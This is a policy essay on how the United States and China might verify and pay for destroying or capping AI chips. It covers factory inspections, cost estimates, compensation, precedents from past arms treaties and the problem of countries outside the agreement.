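AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments needn't wait. It proposes "whole-lab inspection," in which the United States and China would each place inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, question employees and visit data centers. Most AI companies already keep detailed logs, so the inspectors would mainly need permission to read them.

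Whole-lab inspection seems a good answer to the claim that verifying use is impossible with current technology, but each government would have to let its rival see its companies' research. AI Frontiers replies that determined states can steal most of those secrets anyway, but a government might still object to handing them over. Inspectors who came only to count and destroy chips would learn much less, though they might need to enter military sites to search for undeclared chips, which would reduce that advantage. Whole-lab inspection wouldn't find secret projects either, and AI Frontiers relies on audits of chip suppliers to rule those out.

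How much a partial cut simplifies verification depends on what owners may do with the chips they keep. If owners can use those chips freely, nobody has to monitor them, but AI development continues, though more slowly. If the agreement also bans large training runs, inspectors must monitor the remaining chips as they would under the MIRI draft, though there would be fewer chips to monitor.

### Counting only new chips

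A forward-only limit is the easiest option to check, because inspectors could be stationed at a small number of factories. Scher and colleagues note that TSMC makes most AI chips using versions of a single process, which probably only two or three plants support. Two or three companies dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, the specialized memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow the chips from these factories through packaging, testing and server assembly to the data center. They could recognize AI chips by their large memory and matrix-multiplication circuits. The MIRI draft would require any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor to stop making AI chips.

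*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) includes inspections of chip factories as well as data centers among its options. The main gap is China's own supply chain, which is growing and already produces some notable AI chips. Disagreement about Huawei's output shows how little outsiders can tell about such factories without access.

An agreement to destroy chips would need the same monitoring. But inspectors who began work at the factories today would learn nothing about the millions of chips that had already left. With a limit on new chips alone, both governments would have to guess about those existing chips, including the smuggled ones.

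Better records from now on would at least keep the unknown part from growing. In January 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, the Trump administration introduced rules requiring AI chipmakers to run bank-style identity checks on their customers, as part of a policy on selling certain chips to China. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau track sales of American chips. It also wants the government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Both steps would be useful under any of these agreements, especially one requiring a deep cut, where each uncounted chip matters most.

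## What would it cost, and would states accept it?

Half of the world's AI chips in December 2026 probably cost their owners between $390 billion and $550 billion, and would still be worth around $350 billion. These figures are rough because no public source gives a current worldwide total for the chips or for what their owners paid.

### The price of half the stock

According to Epoch AI, Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. That implies a world stock of about 20 million around the end of 2025. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute for AI research and policy, gives 17.1 million. Epoch AI's total may be higher partly because *AI Chip Sales* includes delivered chips that are not yet running and doesn't subtract retired ones.

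The stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of those 20 million were new that year. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, factories would have added another 33 million in 2026, bringing the total to a little over 50 million.

Nvidia's revenue from data-center computing products, a starting point for estimating the cost, was $263.5 billion between February 2022 and October 2025, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. Nvidia supplied just over 60 percent of global compute, so if other chips cost the same per unit of compute, the 2025 stock cost about $440 billion, or $22,000 per H100-equivalent. The chips added in 2026 were presumably cheaper per unit. At an assumed $15,000 per H100-equivalent, they cost $500 billion, bringing the whole stock to $940 billion and half of it to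 $470 billion. The range above comes from varying that assumption between $10,000 and $20,000.

Many of these chips are a few years old. If they lose value evenly over five years, half the stock would now be worth about $350 billion. Its market value might be higher, because demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Destroying half the chips would make the other half more valuable. A cloud company that lost half its hardware could charge more for the rest, so its customers would bear part of the loss.

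A chip's present value is the money its owner still expects to make from it, so adding the owner's lost sales would count the same loss twice. Customers would lose too, because many value AI services at more than they pay for them. To recover $470 billion over five years, owners need these chips to bring in at least $94 billion a year before electricity and staff costs, so customers would have paid at least that much.

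The loss of service would also depend on which half of the world's chips states scrap. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents, which depends on memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If those figures hold for the whole stock, scrapping every chip more than a year old would remove 38 percent of the computing capacity but only 22 percent of the capacity to run agents. Customers would then lose less service than the quota suggests, and each state would keep more usable AI than the negotiators might have intended.

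These prices also don't include servers, networks and buildings. Owners could put replacement chips in the empty racks if the agreement allowed it, but otherwise much of that investment would be wasted too.

### Who would pay?

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. If every owner had to destroy half, these five companies would lose chips worth about $250 billion today.

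American owners would almost certainly demand compensation. The Takings Clause of the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Scher and colleagues mention the clause as a way to move chips into monitored facilities, but destruction would give owners a stronger claim, since they would have nothing left. The government could contest that claim by citing *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), in which the Supreme Court let Virginia order owners to cut down cedar trees that spread disease to nearby apple orchards, without paying for the trees. It might argue that AI chips pose a similar danger to the public, though owners could answer that they had been using the chips legally.

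A government that agreed to compensate chip owners would still have to choose a valuation date, because news of the negotiations could sharply lower chip prices. Paying the price from before the news would protect owners, but taxpayers would overpay if an AI bubble had inflated it. Paying the later price would save public money but give companies a strong reason to fight the agreement or hide their chips.

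Lenders could also lose money. If a treaty required destroying half their chips, Google and Microsoft could keep paying their debts with income from their other businesses. Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave have borrowed against their chips, so destroying the chips would remove both the income that repays the loans and the collateral that secures them. To prevent defaults, governments would have to make sure compensation reached the lenders quickly.

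A forward-only limit would spare these owners and lenders most of the direct loss. It could even make existing chips more valuable, because nobody could buy new ones. Chipmakers such as Nvidia and TSMC would lose sales instead. Nvidia took in $111 billion from computing products in the nine months to October 2025. Cloud companies would still lose money if they had started data centers that they could no longer fill. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

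Cloud companies and chipmakers would therefore lobby for different agreements. Cloud companies would prefer a limit on new chips to the destruction of their own. Chipmakers might tolerate destruction if customers could buy replacements, but such an agreement would accomplish very little. Both groups would oppose a treaty that required destroying existing chips and also stopped production.

### Battleships, missiles and nerve gas

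Scher and colleagues cite several treaties under which governments gave up expensive weapons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 comes closest to a stock cap. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the total tonnage of their battleships and other capital ships, and the treaty listed the ships to scrap by name. US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes had opened the conference by proposing that the three largest navies scrap 66 ships, including 30 American ones and some still under construction. In 1924, the US Navy sank the battleship *Washington*, about three-quarters complete, as a gunnery target.

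The Washington Naval Treaty gave navies six months from its entry into force in 1923 to make the first group of ships unusable, and 18 months to finish scrapping them. Governments agreed mainly because none of them wanted to pay for another naval race so soon after the First World War. Japan accepted three tons of capital ships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain, in return for their promise not to build new fortifications on most of their own islands in the western Pacific. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

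The treaty also let navies convert some ships they would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan turned two hulls into *Akagi* and *Kaga*. All four fought in the Second World War, by which time carriers mattered more than battleships. Negotiators who capped H100-equivalents would run a similar risk if developers found a way to build advanced AI on other hardware.

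START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Scher and colleagues say this required each side to phase out more than four thousand warheads. But the treaty required them to destroy only missiles, silos, bombers and other delivery systems, and they could store the warheads. The United States and Russia met the limits in December 2001, seven years after the treaty took effect. Both had far more weapons than they needed for deterrence, and the Cold War was ending. The United States also paid for much of the dismantling in the former Soviet republics, which is a useful precedent if one side in an AI agreement can't afford to compensate its companies.

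The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further, because it requires members to destroy their entire stockpiles. It took effect in 1997 and set a deadline of ten years, with a possible extension to 2012. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in July 2023, 11 years after the extended deadline. Much of the delay came from the difficulty of disposing of nerve and mustard agents safely near towns, which wouldn't apply to chips. Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, so the treaty required the United States to give up weapons it had largely decided it didn't want.

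A three-year-old AI chip can still answer customers' questions or help design a drug, whereas a surplus warhead or a leaking gas shell does nothing for the civilian economy. Navies could sink obsolete battleships without closing any businesses, and governments owned most of the weapons in these treaties. The precedents therefore don't show that states would destroy a productive asset worth hundreds of billions of dollars, most of it in private hands.

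Past arms treaties still show how rivals can carry out such a deal. Governments that distrusted each other exchanged inventories, agreed on what to destroy and set deadlines. START I involved hundreds of inspections in its first few years. Governments can also bring private companies under such an agreement, as Congress did in 1998 when it passed a law requiring American firms to comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members of that treaty declared 97 chemical weapons factories, destroyed most of them and converted others to peaceful use. An AI agreement could make similar exceptions for data centers that do especially valuable work.

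### Equal cuts or equal ceilings?

The United States has far more compute to destroy than China. About 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If those shares hold for a world stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, the United States has 36 million and China 5 million. The table shows three ways they could divide the cuts.

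| Rule | US keeps | China keeps | US destroys | China destroys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each destroys half | 18 million | 2.5 million | 18 million | 2.5 million |
| Each may keep 5 million | 5 million | 5 million | 31 million | 0 |
| US may keep 5 million, China 2.5 million | 5 million | 2.5 million | 31 million | 2.5 million |

An equal percentage cut would preserve the United States' 7.2-to-1 compute advantage over China. American negotiators could call that fair because both countries would give up the same share of their compute, but Chinese negotiators would see it as making their disadvantage permanent. Equal ceilings would remove the American lead, but the United States would have to destroy 86 percent of its stock while China destroyed nothing. The unequal ceilings in the last row resemble the naval ratios of 1922, and each government would dislike something about them.

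States would also disagree about the unit of measurement. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article on Epoch AI's data, reports that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but that many of them are less powerful. A quota that counted chips would make China destroy more of them for a given reduction in computing power. Negotiators would probably count H100-equivalents, though even these understate the differences in how well chips run AI agents.

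If the agreement collapsed, the United States would soon have more compute than China, even if both had been held to the same ceiling. If Nvidia made 60 percent of the computing capacity added in 2026, it made about 20 million H100-equivalents, enough to replace a stock of 5 million in three months. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made less than 4 percent as much as Nvidia, so Huawei would need more than six years to replace the same stock at its 2026 rate. Huawei's output could fall to about 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 if China can't get foreign memory chips.

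This makes destruction riskier for China than the table suggests. American export controls prevent Chinese companies from legally buying Nvidia's best chips, so they would find it very hard to replace many of the chips they destroyed. China would have good reason to insist on limits at chip factories before it destroyed any chips. Most of those factories are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims and which could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of nuclear inspections. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

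The two sides could also destroy their chips in stages, as the United States and Russia did with nuclear arms under START I. Each would scrap a small share, wait for inspectors to confirm that the other had done the same, and then continue. This would limit how much either could lose if the other stopped, but it wouldn't settle how much compute each should have at the end.

### What the two governments want

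Neither the US nor the Chinese government appears close to accepting even a slowdown. In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower frontier AI development. President Trump rejected new limits when he met President Xi in Washington later that month. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes Trump as intending to leave advanced AI regulation "exactly where it is." Xi said that AI should remain "under human control," which doesn't commit China to owning fewer chips or training smaller models.

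The meeting produced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) says the governments planned another exchange on AI's risks and benefits by November.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including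 those Chinese companies rent abroad. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Bessent's position would make equal ceilings very hard for Washington to accept. Equal percentage cuts would preserve the American lead, but *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not agree to a deal that puts it permanently in second place. Salib and Goldstein want the United States to use the threat of "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. If they and Bessent are both right, each government would reject the form of destruction the other could accept most easily. A deal would need terms beyond chip limits, just as the 1922 agreement on Japan's naval ratio needed terms beyond the ratio itself.

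Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their own, milder agreement doesn't exist. They expect that to change if leaders come to believe superintelligence could kill everyone, and argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough. They propose starting with less demanding steps, such as transparency and confidence-building measures, and adding stricter ones as support grows.

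A leader who accepted that risk would probably think $350 billion a small price to reduce it. But fear of AI wouldn't by itself make either government trust the other, and it could deepen their distrust. A leader who thinks superintelligence is dangerous and close may be especially afraid of destroying chips while a rival secretly keeps some. Such a leader might also prefer to keep chips under inspection rather than destroy them, if that offered similar protection.

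### If some countries refuse

An agreement wouldn't need every country to join. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could keep outsiders from building superintelligence. Members would refuse to sell them chips and chipmaking equipment, and prohibit their citizens and companies from helping with banned research. They could also block imports of outsiders' AI services, so companies outside the coalition couldn't profit by ignoring the rules. The chips outsiders already had would gradually wear out.

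MIRI concedes that holdouts would still cause trouble. They could attract researchers from member countries, host secret projects for member governments, or develop algorithms that need fewer chips. Monitoring them would be expensive, especially early on, when few members would share the cost. MIRI therefore considers it vital that every country with a very large number of advanced chips join.

Deep cuts by the United States and China would make other countries' compute matter more. The two have about 82 percent of the world's compute, which leaves about 9 million H100-equivalents elsewhere, a quarter of the American stock. If they each cut their stocks to 5 million, the rest of the world would have almost as much as both of them combined. American companies own some of those 9 million. Washington could order the companies to destroy or remove their chips, but it would need host governments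 to agree or would have to put heavy pressure on them. Countries that had bought chips to depend less on the United States and China would have little reason to scrap them unless the two powers offered something in return.
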